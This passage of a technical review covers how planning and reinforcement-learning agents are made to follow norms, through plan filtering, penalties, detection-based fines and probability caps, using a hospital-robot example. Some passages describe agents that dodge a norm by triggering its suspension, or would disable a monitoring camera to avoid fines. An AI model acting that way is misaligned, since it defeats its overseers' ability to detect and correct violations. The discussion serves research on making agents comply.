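Some agents choose complete plans instead of single actions. A belief-desire-intention agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and plans it has committed to. It usually takes its plans from a library that a programmer wrote. A designer can make such an agent follow a norm by checking each plan before the agent commits to it.

Some earlier designs removed a plan from the library entirely if it could violate a norm. In *Nu-BDI*, Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues remove only the versions of the plan that would violate the norm. In their example, an emergency team has a plan to evacuate people from one area to another during a flood. If a norm forbids evacuating anyone to area 3, the plan stays in the library, but the agent can no longer choose area 3 as the destination.

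Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, go further and simulate each plan step by step, because a plan can bring a norm into force. In their version of the flood example, the team must isolate area 1, evacuate its residents and send emergency workers there from a nearby area. Evacuating people into an unsafe area is forbidden, and area 2 is classed as unsafe only once area 1 is isolated. Three of the six possible versions of the plan evacuate residents to area 2, so they violate the norm at the second step. A program that checked the plans only against the norms in force at the start would have accepted them.

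The simulation assumes that every action succeeds. If the hospital robot used it, the filter would delete Route A but keep Route B, despite its 5% risk, because the simulated robot always gets past the ward door as intended.

Plans can come from a solver instead of a library. In answer set programming, a programmer describes a problem with logical rules, and a solver finds the combinations of facts that satisfy all of them. Each combination can represent a plan, and a rule requiring zero forbidden actions removes every plan that contains one. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) builds on a system of this kind that has three modes. In "Safe" mode, the agent excludes forbidden actions and prefers those that the rules explicitly permit. In "Normal" mode, it also excludes forbidden actions but puts the shortest plan first. In "Risky" mode, it takes the shortest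 plan and ignores the rules.

The authors' objection to the Risky mode is that it treats all violations alike. In their example, a self-driving car can reach its destination in three ways:

- It can drive past pedestrians who are crossing the street.
- It can enter a "Do not enter" street and then drive at 65 miles per hour where the limit is 45.
- It can enter the same street but keep to the speed limit afterwards.

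The plans have the same length, so the Risky mode ranks them equally. Tummala and Inclezan give each violation between one and three penalty points and choose the plan with the fewest points. The second plan gets six points and the third gets three. But failing to stop for the pedestrians also adds three points, so the first plan can tie with the third on this scale. Tummala and Inclezan therefore refine the penalties to prevent harm to people.

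### Repairing a policy that already exists

Retraining an agent whenever a norm changes can be slow and expensive. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) propose keeping the learned policy and correcting it during operation. Their program uses answer set programming to plan k steps ahead. If several plans are equally compliant, it chooses the one closest to the learned policy.

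The program checks a plan against everything the environment might do. One test case is a game in which a gardener must cross a grid without stepping on plants or frogs. The plants stay still, but the frogs can move in any direction. For each candidate plan, the solver checks whether any possible movement of the frogs within the next k steps would make the gardener step on one. Like the backward calculation, this requires a list of possible outcomes but no probabilities.

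Planning ahead reduces the number of traps the agent enters. Adam and Eiter point out that the normative supervisor is essentially the special case k = 1. With any fixed k, the agent can still enter a trap if the forbidden state is more than k moves away. If the hospital's one-way corridor is five squares long, a robot at the junction is six moves from the ward. A program with k = 4 allows the robot to enter the corridor, while the backward calculation rules this out however long the corridor is.

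The method limits k because the search is hard. A plan of this type is a fixed sequence of actions that must work whatever happens, and finding one of unlimited length can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. On a 100 by 100 grid with 250 frogs, when the program considered only squares within three of the gardener, planning one step ahead took about 0.3 seconds per move and planning six steps ahead took about 1.4 seconds. With a radius of five, planning six steps ahead took 6.5 seconds.

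A fixed sequence also cannot respond to new information. There may be no safe sequence for crossing a corridor where somebody is walking, even though "wait until they have passed, then go" would be safe. The program partly makes up for this by replanning after every move or every few moves.

*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) brings this approach to deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network. It combines planning in answer set programming with training, so that the agent learns the norms as it trains.

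### Restricting the policies the agent may choose from

A designer can also apply the restriction to policies as a whole. Neufeld describes an approach in which the agent first finds the "maximally compliant" policies, those with the lowest expected number of violations, and then picks the one among them that earns the most reward.

To learn such a policy, the agent estimates each action's expected task reward and a violation score that falls by one for every expected violation. In each state, it considers only the actions with the best violation score and takes the one with the highest expected task reward. For the hospital robot, the violation scores are −1 for Route A, −0.05 for Route B, −0.001 for Route C and 0 for staying in the dock, so the robot stays. If the hospital removed that option, the robot would take Route C, even if Route B earned 8,000 instead of 8, because task reward only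 matters between actions with equal violation scores.

The violation score is calculated like a penalty but works as a filter. Neufeld cites a proof that the number of points assigned to each violation, whether 1 or 100, doesn't change which policies come out as maximally compliant.

The discount factor affects which plan the agent chooses. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 and one eleven steps from now for about 0.31, so the agent would choose those two violations over one now.

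### When no permitted action is left

Removal can leave the agent with nothing to choose from, and the methods handle this differently.

| Method | What it needs to know | What it does when nothing is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Shield based on the backward calculation | Every possible transition | This cannot happen if the agent starts outside U. Inside U, the shield offers no guarantee. |
| Probabilistic shield (Jansen and colleagues) | The probability of each transition | It keeps the least risky action, however risky that is. |
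| Learned permissions (Scheutz and Little) | Demonstrations that cover the task | It has no permitted action for states that no demonstrator reached. |
| Normative supervisor (Neufeld and colleagues) | The current state, the available actions and what counts as a violation | It picks the action that conflicts with the fewest norms. |
| Plan filtering (Meneguzzi and colleagues) | The intended effects of every action | It ranks the plans by their benefits minus the cost of their violations, or discards them all if the designer prefers. |
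| Policy-aware planning (Tummala and Inclezan) | The effects of every action and the rules that apply to it | The original Safe and Normal modes return no plan. With penalties, the agent can take the plan with the fewest points. |
| Policy repair (Adam and Eiter) | Every possible outcome within k steps | It minimises the total penalty in the worst case. |
| Maximally compliant policies (Neufeld) | A signal for each violation during training | It uses the policy with the fewest expected violations. |

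Stopping is not always a safe default. The trains in Bench-Capon's example must not stop in the tunnel, and Pac-Man can break the rule by standing still if a ghost runs into him. Adam and Eiter also apply their method to a network router with room to store 18 items. One norm forbids the router from deleting high-priority items until they are 20 time steps old. In one test, so many requests for these items arrived that the items filled the storage, and violations became unavoidable.

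Most of the methods therefore look for the least bad violation, which requires a way to compare violations. The supervisor counts the norms that each action conflicts with. This is simple, but it gives a trivial norm the same weight as a serious one, and the result can depend on how the norms are written. The rule against eating ghosts is two norms in the program, one for each ghost. A designer who splits a rule into several overlapping norms gives it more weight without meaning to. Adam and Eiter, like Tummala and Inclezan, use penalties of different sizes instead, so somebody has to decide how serious each violation is.

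Sometimes the agent has no permitted plan at the start. In a game Neufeld uses, a merchant carries goods across a map to a market and must not enter areas where bandits attack. Every move has to bring the merchant closer to the market, and the map forces it through one dangerous area but lets it avoid a second one further on. The backward calculation puts the starting square in U because every route includes a violation, and from there it cannot distinguish routes through one dangerous area from routes through both. It becomes useful again only after the merchant has left the first area. An agent that minimises the expected number of violations can plan from the start to enter the first area and go round the second.

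## Lowering the value of forbidden states

A designer can also charge the agent for each violation. For each option, the agent then calculates

value = expected reward − penalty × expected number of violations

and takes the option with the highest result. The designer deletes nothing, so the agent always has something to choose. A penalty also doesn't require a model of the surroundings, because a reinforcement learner can find out by trial and error which actions lead to penalties. The hard part is choosing the size of the penalty.

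### How the penalty sets the level of risk

Suppose the hospital robot pays a penalty P each time it enters the ward without permission, and that this happens at most once per trip. Its four choices are then worth:

- Route A: 10 − P
- Route B: 8 − 0.05P
- Route C: 5 − 0.001P
- Stay in the dock: 0

Route B is better than Route A when 8 − 0.05P is greater than 10 − P, which is true when P is greater than 2/0.95, or about 2.1. The other thresholds come from the same kind of comparison.

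| Penalty per violation | Robot's choice | Reward per trip | Expected violations in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.1 | Route A | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2.1 to 61 | Route B | 8 | 50 |
| 61 to 5,000 | Route C | 5 | 1 |
| Above 5,000 | Stay | 0 | 0 |

The robot's behaviour changes in jumps as the penalty rises. Raising the penalty from 3 to 60 has no effect, but raising it from 60 to 62 cuts violations by a factor of 50. By choosing the penalty, the designer is choosing a level of risk, which is why some critics say that agents weigh penalties against the benefits of breaking the rule.

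Each threshold equals the extra reward from the riskier option divided by the extra risk. Route B earns 3 more than Route C and adds 4.9 percentage points of risk, so the threshold between them is 3/0.049, or about 61. The right penalty therefore depends on how much the agent could gain from the riskier option. If an urgent delivery makes Route B worth 80 instead of 8, while Route C is still worth 5, the threshold rises to about 1,530, and a penalty of 100 no longer keeps the robot out of the corridor by the ward.

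*Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that whenever failure can be avoided, a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy avoid it. With any penalty above 5,000, the robot avoids failure, but only because it stops making deliveries.

### The risk that published penalties accept

A designer can also set the penalty according to how much risk is acceptable. With a penalty P, a delivery with a value of 5 is worth attempting as long as the probability of a violation is below 5/P. A hospital that tolerates at most one violation in 10,000 trips would need a penalty of at least 50,000 for this delivery.

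Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of test to reward functions from self-driving car research. They compared arriving safely, crashing halfway and staying parked, and used these outcomes to calculate the crash rate at which a reward function gives driving and staying parked the same value.

Of the nine reward functions with enough detail for the calculation, seven gave a higher value to crashing halfway than to staying parked. This can happen when a reward function gives points for progress. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 5 points for a crash, crashing halfway through a 20-kilometre trip leaves it with 5 points, while a parked car has none.

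The other two ranked the outcomes correctly but still allowed far too much risk. The strictest of the nine would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, according to a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

A practical argument for small penalties is that a car still learning to drive crashes often, so a heavy penalty can teach it not to move. It then never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the car improves.

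### A separate punishment for each norm

An agent usually has to follow several norms, some more serious than others. In 2019 De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, named after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. It gives a learning agent a set of temporal-logic formulas and a reward for satisfying each one. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, instead presents a normative restraining bolt that pairs each violation specification with its own punishment.

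At each step the agent receives

R′ = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ,

where R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward and the sum adds the punishment rᵢ for every norm whose automaton reaches its "violated" state at that step. Because the automaton then resets, the agent pays once for each violation. If the punishment is 100 for entering the ward and 30 for delivering a blood sample late, a robot that does both on the same trip loses 130.

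Separate punishments also give an agent that has broken one norm a reason to keep the rest. If the designer joined all the norms into a single formula, that agent would gain nothing by keeping the others.

The reset affects the total penalty for each visit. If every visit to the ward lasts five steps, the robot is penalised five times per visit. All the thresholds in the table then fall to a fifth of their original values, and the robot switches from Route B to Route C at a penalty of about 12 instead of 61.

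Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012) count violations similarly in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*. In their programming language, an agent incurs a single sanction for missing an obligation's deadline, but a sanction every time it breaks a prohibition. For instance, a conference that forbids papers longer than eight pages rejects each overlong paper an author submits.

Because the agent is penalised only for violations, it can also escape the penalty by making the norm stop applying, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. For example, if the hospital suspends the ward rule during a fire alarm, a robot that can set off the alarm could then drive through the ward without penalty. To address this, Alcaraz adds a separate signal that tracks whether a norm is suspended. The agent counts as responsible for the suspension if it chose an action that made the suspension more likely than another available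 action would have.

### Why paying for compliance goes wrong

The original restraining bolt rewards the agent for satisfying a formula, which causes problems with conditional norms. "If you are at a tree, do not take wood" is true whenever the agent is not at a tree, so the agent is rewarded at almost every step and accumulates more reward the longer the run lasts. In experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, agents got stuck in cycles for this reason.

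Raising or lowering the reward doesn't always help. Neufeld and colleagues show this with a small version of their travelling merchant game, in which the merchant earns 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for unloading it at the market. The merchant starts in an area where bandits attack. It can fight its way out and go to market, or it can keep trying to escape, which always fails. After 15 failed attempts, the run ends and the merchant loses 50 points.

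The norm forbids taking wood, and the merchant receives a payment r for every step on which it complies. With a discount factor of 0.9, the payment has to meet two conditions:

- To make obeying the norm better than taking the wood, r must be more than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1. This is the value of collecting the wood and selling it six steps later.
- To make going to market better than staying with the bandits, r must be less than about 60. Going to market takes 10 steps and staying takes 15, so the merchant gets five extra payments for staying.

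No reward meets both conditions. A different discount factor might solve the problem, but the designer may already have tuned it to help the agent learn its main task.

If the designer instead punishes the merchant for taking wood, the punishment must still exceed 103.1. But the merchant now earns nothing by staying with the bandits, so the punishment no longer has an upper limit.

### Finding the right size by trial and error

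The simplest method is to guess a penalty, train the agent, watch what it does and adjust the penalty. Neufeld and colleagues used this method to set penalties of 5, 120, 100 and 50 for four norms. It is also common in research on self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a basic design with a collision penalty set by hand. Other designs in the review increase the penalty with the car's speed at impact, or penalise the car for getting close to a collision.

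A penalty that works in the designer's tests may not work elsewhere, because its effect depends on the learning algorithm, the length of training and the situations tested. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial versions. The extra training may let the agent find a violation that gains more reward than the penalty removes, which the trial versions never found.

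### Calculating the smallest penalty that works

In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues calculated the penalties instead of guessing them. They describe each policy by its expected task reward and its expected number of violations of each norm, discounting later rewards and violations. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration then finds every policy that is best for some set of penalties.

All four of the robot's choices pass this test, but a sensible option can fail it. For example, a Route D with a reward of 6 and a 4% risk would be safer than Route B and earn more than Route C. But it would beat Route B only if the penalty were above 200, and Route C only if the penalty were below about 26, so no penalty would make the robot choose it.

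The second part of the calculation is a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under a set of linear conditions. The designer picks the desired policy, and the program finds the smallest penalties that make it the best:

minimise r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N, where each rᵢ is greater than 0 and

value of the desired policy ≥ value of every other policy + ε.

Here ε is a small positive margin that prevents ties. If the hospital wants Route C, the conditions for the robot are:

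- 5 − 0.001r ≥ 10 − r + ε
- 5 − 0.001r ≥ 8 − 0.05r + ε
- 5 − 0.001r ≥ ε

The smallest solution is just above 61. Neufeld and colleagues instead aim for the maximally compliant policy, taking the norms in order of priority. That policy requires the robot to stay in the dock, and the smallest penalty that keeps it there is just above 5,000.

The calculation often shows that hand-picked penalties are larger than necessary. For two of the merchant's norms, trial and error produced penalties of 5 and 120, while the calculation gives 2.9 and 67.7.

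The main drawback is the amount of computation required. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. A robot with four actions and 200 pairs of position and automaton state could have 4²⁰⁰ policies, or about 10¹²⁰. Real cases are far smaller, but for one pair of norms in the merchant's game the calculation still took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The designer has to run the calculation only once, before training begins.

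### A formula for the worst case

A designer who doesn't know the task rewards in advance can use a formula instead. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. Their penalty is

(highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C.

D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish the task. C measures how much control the agent has over the outcome. For each pair of policies, there is a starting point where their probabilities of finishing safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

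If each of the robot's trips counts as one step, D is 1. The rewards range from 0 to 10. The two policies that differ least in safety are Route C, which is safe 99.9% of the time, and staying in the dock, which is always safe, so C is 0.001. The formula gives a penalty of 10,000.

This is twice what the robot needs, because the formula has to work for any rewards between 0 and 10, including a case where Route C earns 10. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe their penalty as an exact bound, meaning that with any smaller penalty the agent's best policy is always unsafe. The robot is a counterexample, because a smaller penalty of 6,000 keeps it in the dock.

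Calculating D and C exactly would require information about every policy, so the paper also gives a method that an agent can use as it learns. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and uses the difference as its penalty for reaching an unsafe state. In simulated navigation tasks, agents using this method learned to reach their goals while avoiding hazards, and did better than several established methods.

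Choosing an enormous penalty to be on the safe side can slow learning. In tests in a small grid containing lava, where a random move replaced the agent's chosen move a quarter of the time, small penalties led to more failures, and large ones made the agent take longer to learn.

### Searching through samples

When there are too many policies to list, a designer can try a sample of penalties and keep the best. Neufeld and colleagues did this in 2026 for neural-network agents that play Pac-Man. For each set of norms, they tested 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. A search program picked new combinations based on how the earlier ones had performed. For every combination, they trained five agents and scored them on how well they played and how well they followed the norms.

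For the norm against eating ghosts, the best penalty was 1,637, although a ghost is worth only 200 points. This is partly because the search looks for a penalty that works well, not the smallest one. Neufeld and colleagues also ran the search on the merchant's game. The penalties it found differed from those calculated exactly but led to the same policy, just as penalties of 62 and 4,000 both send the hospital robot along Route C.

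Larger penalties did not always improve compliance. When two norms conflicted, setting the penalty for one too high could make the agent break the other more often.

The result also depends on how the designer scores the agents. Neufeld and colleagues chose a score that accepts slightly more violations of an important norm if this greatly improves compliance with a less important one. They rejected a strict ranking of the norms, arguing that a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage.

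Sampling avoids the enormous list of policies, but it still takes a lot of computing time. The longest training runs took about five hours per agent on a single processor core. At that rate, 100 combinations with five agents each would take 2,500 hours on one core.

### Penalties that arrive late

Even a well-chosen penalty can have little effect if it comes long after the decision that caused it. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a penalty of 100 that comes 50 steps later counts as 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5. If a shortcut earns the robot 1 extra point now and leads to a certain violation 50 steps later, the robot takes it. The penalty would have to be about 19,400 to count as 100 at the time of the decision. With a discount factor of 0.99, the original penalty would still count as about 61.

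*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large the penalty must be when an action makes a violation unavoidable some steps later. In its model, which has no randomness, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and loses C points at every step. (This C is a penalty, not the measure of control in the previous formula.) Suppose a bad action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. In the case most favourable to the bad action, the agent earns the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps before the losses begin. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. The safe action is always better if

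C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The required penalty C grows exponentially with the delay H. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, C must be more than about 1.9 when H is 10, and more than about 193 when H is 50.

Discounting also weakens the formal guarantees, because Neufeld and colleagues prove only that their maximally compliant policies minimise the discounted count of violations.

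Discounting treats a violation as less important because it happens later, which is doubtful. Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), use it to keep the total penalty for violations finite, but call it debatable. They consider counting violations equally up to a fixed number of steps ahead, but the agent would then ignore anything beyond that point. They also consider minimising the average penalty per step over an endless run, but then any violation that eventually stops would count for nothing.

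Knox and colleagues separate the definition of the task from the method of learning. They leave out discounting when they calculate the value of outcomes under a reward function, even though most of the systems they reviewed use it to make learning easier. A designer can likewise train the robot with discounting and then count its violations without discounting them.

Late penalties are also harder to learn from, because the agent must work out which of its many earlier actions was responsible. One Pac-Man norm requires the player to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and the penalty comes only when the score reaches 100. When this norm conflicted with the ban on eating ghosts, agents that learned from screen images failed to find a good policy.

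### Penalties that depend on getting caught

Unlike a built-in penalty, a fine depends on somebody noticing the violation. *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010) includes the probability of detection in the agent's model of the world by giving each forbidden action two possible outcomes. If the violation is detected, the agent moves to a copy of the world in which it suffers the consequences. Otherwise, it carries on as if nothing had happened.

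In 2012 Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues introduced the normative Markov decision process, which adds norms and sanctions to the ordinary model. They intended it for agents that need to estimate the value and risks of an electronic contract before signing it. In *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi include a detection probability for each norm and state. In their version, a sanction can be a fine, a forced move to another state, or both.

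For a self-interested agent that faces only fines, the formula becomes

value = expected reward − fine × probability of detection × expected number of violations.

Suppose the fine is 100 and the hospital detects 20% of violations, so the expected fine per violation is only 20. Route A is then worth −10, Route B 7 and Route C 4.98, so the robot takes Route B. If the hospital detected every violation, Route B would be worth 3 and Route C 4.9, and the robot would take Route C. For the robot to choose Route C, the hospital must detect more than 61% of violations or, at the current detection rate, raise the fine above 306.

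The robot would also gain from avoiding detection. If it could switch off the only camera in the ward, Route A would be worth 10, 3 more than its best option with the camera on. It would therefore give up as much as 3 points of reward to disable the camera.

An agent doesn't need to know the probability of detection in advance. *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) simulates a driver who can stop at a legal parking space for 20 points or an illegal one for 50. If the authority detects illegal parking, the driver loses 100 points instead. If the probability of detection is d, illegal parking is worth 50(1 − d) − 100d, or 50 − 150d, points on average, which equals the value of legal parking when d is 0.2.

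The simulated driver knew neither the penalty nor the chance of getting caught. One of the two learning algorithms switched to legal parking at a detection probability of about 0.22, close to the calculated value. The other had difficulty choosing between the spaces when detection was rare.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues first let the drivers learn that nobody enforced the rule, then began to punish every violation. The drivers soon switched to legal parking. The researchers suggest that, because agents need time to notice such changes, an authority could spend less on monitoring and still get the compliance it wants.

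*Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) compares self-interested agents with agents that always comply, which measures how much an agent loses by complying.

Detection also costs the authority money. In the simulation by Fagundes and colleagues, agents travel along lanes with a required direction, and the authority fines those it catches going the wrong way. The cost of monitoring rises exponentially with the probability of detection. With ten agents on the road, the authority profited most from fines when it detected only 3% of violations. Fagundes and colleagues warn that, at that detection rate, self-interested agents may break the rules so often that the norms no longer keep traffic in order.

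## Setting a limit on the probability of violation

Removing every risky plan keeps the hospital robot in the dock, and a penalty controls its risk only indirectly, because the designer has to work out how large to make the penalty. A third option is a violation cap, where the designer states how much risk is acceptable and the agent earns as much reward as it can within that limit.

Suppose the hospital accepts a violation on at most 1% of trips. This rules out Route A, which has a 100% risk, and Route B, which has a 5% risk. Route C earns the most of the remaining options, with a reward of 5 and a risk of 0.1%.

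### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual model for a cap is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a limit to the ordinary model. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a policy feasible if its expected total cost over a run is no higher than a threshold κ. The agent then has to

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ κ.

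If each violation has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected total cost is the expected number of violations. For a robot that can enter the ward at most once per trip, this number equals the probability of a violation.

The expected number of violations differs from the probability of violation when one run can contain several violations. The expected number is never lower than the probability of at least one violation, so a cap on the expected number also limits the probability, but it can be much stricter than the same cap on the probability. If each visit to the ward lasts five steps and every step counts as a violation, a cap of 0.01 expected violations per trip allows a visit on only 0.2% of trips, compared with 1% under a probability cap of 0.01.

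A cap limits the risk of the whole run, unlike a shield that limits the risk of each action. The combined risk of the ten slightly risky doors in the earlier corridor therefore exceeds a cap of 1%.

### Why the best policy may be random

Route C uses only a tenth of the risk that the hospital accepts. The robot can use the rest by choosing its route at random before each trip. If it takes Route B with probability q and Route C otherwise, it meets the cap exactly when

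0.05q + 0.001(1 − q) = 0.01,

which gives q ≈ 0.184. Taking Route B on 18.4% of trips and Route C on the others earns 5.55 per trip on average, compared with 5 for Route C alone. In 1,000 trips the hospital can expect ten violations, about nine of them on Route B.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) studies this kind of random choice for problems such as planning a landing on Mars. With K constraints, a controller never needs to choose between more than K + 1 plans. The robot has one constraint, so two routes are enough. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a tighter bound for its own model by counting only constraints that restrict the best policy, and by counting overlapping ones once.

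A hospital may still refuse the mixture, because the 1% is an average over trips and the risk on any trip by Route B is 5%. But if the robot doesn't choose its route at random, it gives up reward. It can also end up with a route that no penalty would select, such as Route D from the previous section, which has a reward of 6 and a risk of 4%. Under a cap of 4%, Route D is the best single route, but a mixture of B and C earns 7.39 at the same risk.

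### The Lagrange multiplier

To find a policy that meets a cap, many algorithms turn the cap into a penalty and adjust it. They use the Lagrangian,

L = expected reward − λ × (expected violations − cap),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". The agent looks for the policy with the highest L at the current price. The algorithm then raises the price if violations exceed the cap and lowers it if they fall below:

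new λ = max(0, λ + η × (violation rate − cap)),

where η sets the size of each adjustment.

Suppose η is 10, λ starts at zero and the algorithm knows the exact violation rate of each route. In the first round the robot takes Route A, and λ rises to 9.9, which makes Route B the best choice. Route B exceeds the cap by 4 percentage points, so λ rises by 0.4 per round and passes 61.2 after 129 more rounds. The robot then switches to Route C, which is 0.9 percentage points under the cap, so λ falls by 0.09 per round until Route B becomes the best choice again.

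From then on the robot alternates between the two routes. It takes Route B 18.4% of the time on average over many rounds, which is the right mixture. But if the designer stops the training, the robot keeps whichever route it was using, so it either breaks the cap or earns less than it could.

Fixing the penalty at 61.2 doesn't solve this, because Routes B and C are then both worth 4.94, and so is every mixture of them, including always taking Route B. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the hope that the right fixed penalty will solve the constrained problem. Unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, a constrained one may have no optimal policy without randomness. The designer therefore needs the cap as well as the penalty to find the mixture. *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) proves that, in its model with one constraint, the solution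 mixes two policies that are both optimal at the same λ and differ in at most one state.

At λ = 61.2, the Lagrangian L is 4.94 + 61.2 × 0.01, or 5.55, which is 0.55 more than the 5 earned by the best single route. Ono and colleagues prove that this difference, known as the duality gap, equals the gain from choosing between routes at random.

In practice, a neural network takes time to adapt when the multiplier changes. The multiplier keeps rising in the meantime and ends up too high. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this delay makes training swing between violations and excessive caution. The problem is worse when a network learns a separate multiplier for each state, so the paper adds a penalty that grows with the square of the amount by which the agent exceeds the limit.

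Other researchers borrow from control engineering. The ordinary update reacts only to accumulated error, so in 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added terms for the current error and its rate of change, much as a thermostat slows the heating before the room reaches its target. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The controller reduced the swings in simulation, but the paper leaves tests on real robots to future work.

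### Violations during training

A cap on the finished policy doesn't limit violations while the agent is learning. If each round in the example above consists of 100 trips, the robot will commit about 745 violations on average before it first switches to Route C. Starting with λ at 100 would be safer, because the robot would take Route C for the first 431 rounds, with about 43 violations. However, an agent that learns by trial and error has to try Route B at some point to find out how risky it is.

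*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) calculates how much experience an agent needs. Its strict setting requires a "zero-violation" policy, which here means a policy that never exceeds the cap, not one that never breaks the rule. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of training runs is at most proportional to

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of a run and ε the acceptable loss of reward. The last term, ζ, is how far below the cap the safest policy keeps the probability of violation. For the robot it is 0.01, because staying in the dock is one percentage point safer than the cap requires. Halving the cap halves ζ and quadruples the bound. With a cap of zero, ζ is zero and the bound is infinite.

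Many researchers avoid the problem by training in simulation. *SB-TRPO* (2025) aims for zero violations after training and assumes that a simulator or other controlled environment confines any harm done during training. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues against relying on simulation alone, because no simulation captures everything that matters in the real world and an agent that keeps learning after deployment will still try actions with unknown results. Another option is to train the agent only on records of earlier behaviour, as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does. The agent then causes no violations while it learns, but it can learn only from what the records contain.

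### Constraints of the form "with probability at least p"

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attach the limit to a temporal-logic formula. An example is "with probability at least 0.5, reach the goal and avoid the pit". They note that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of a system's components. For the hospital robot, the cap becomes

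P≥0.99(¬ward U delivered).

The robot must have at least a 99% chance of staying out of the ward until it has delivered its supplies. Staying in the dock fails this test, because "until" requires the delivery to happen.

Their procedure builds on policy improvement, a standard method that changes a policy one state at a time:

1. Start with a policy that meets the limit.
2. In each state, calculate the chance of satisfying the formula if the agent takes a given action now and follows the current policy afterwards.
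3. Discard the actions for which this chance is below the limit.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if it improves on the current one.
5. Repeat until a full pass through the states changes nothing.

The result is only a local optimum, meaning no single permitted change improves it. A better policy may need two changes at once. In one test on a map with six states, the procedure stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best policy was worth 78.71. The two policies differ in two states. In one of those states, the procedure had started with the best policy's action but replaced it because the replacement raised the value from 14.64 to 26.03.

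Makarova and Abbas try to escape such traps by sometimes choosing a permitted action at random, even if it lowers the reward. On a harder formula that required the agent to avoid a hazard on the way to its goal, their best setting found the true optimum in 42 of 100 runs. They search only among policies without randomness, so even a perfect search would give the hospital robot Route C and miss the mixture worth 5.55.

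The proof also assumes that step 3 keeps the whole run within the limit, which isn't always true. Suppose the robot must pass through one door with an unavoidable risk of 0.9%. It can then pass through a second door slowly with no risk or quickly with a risk of 0.8%. Passing quickly leaves a 99.2% chance of success from the second door, so step 3 allows it, but the chance of success from the start is only 98.3%. A designer can fix this by recalculating the chance from the start before accepting any change.

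### Zero tolerance and the car in the garage

*SB-TRPO* objects to caps above zero, arguing that safety means no unsafe events and that a positive limit confuses the goal with a setting of the algorithm. This is reasonable when the task can be done safely, but when every way of doing it carries some risk, a cap of zero stops the agent from doing it at all.

Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car that stays in the garage. If the garage is perfectly safe and avoiding collisions takes strict priority over everything else, even a tiny risk of collision on the road rules out driving.

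Strict priority causes trouble even when no option is perfectly safe, because the agent will ignore its task and all its less important norms to make the worst violation slightly less likely. Neufeld and colleagues therefore weight compliance with each norm by a number b raised to the power of the norm's rank. With b = 10, a norm of rank 2 has a weight of 100 and one of rank 1 has a weight of 10. One extra percentage point of violations of the more important norm then improves the score if it prevents more than ten points of violations of the other. In their Pac-Man tests, raising b brought mostly marginal gains for the more important norm and made compliance with the other much worse.

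### Absolute prohibitions and risk in moral philosophy

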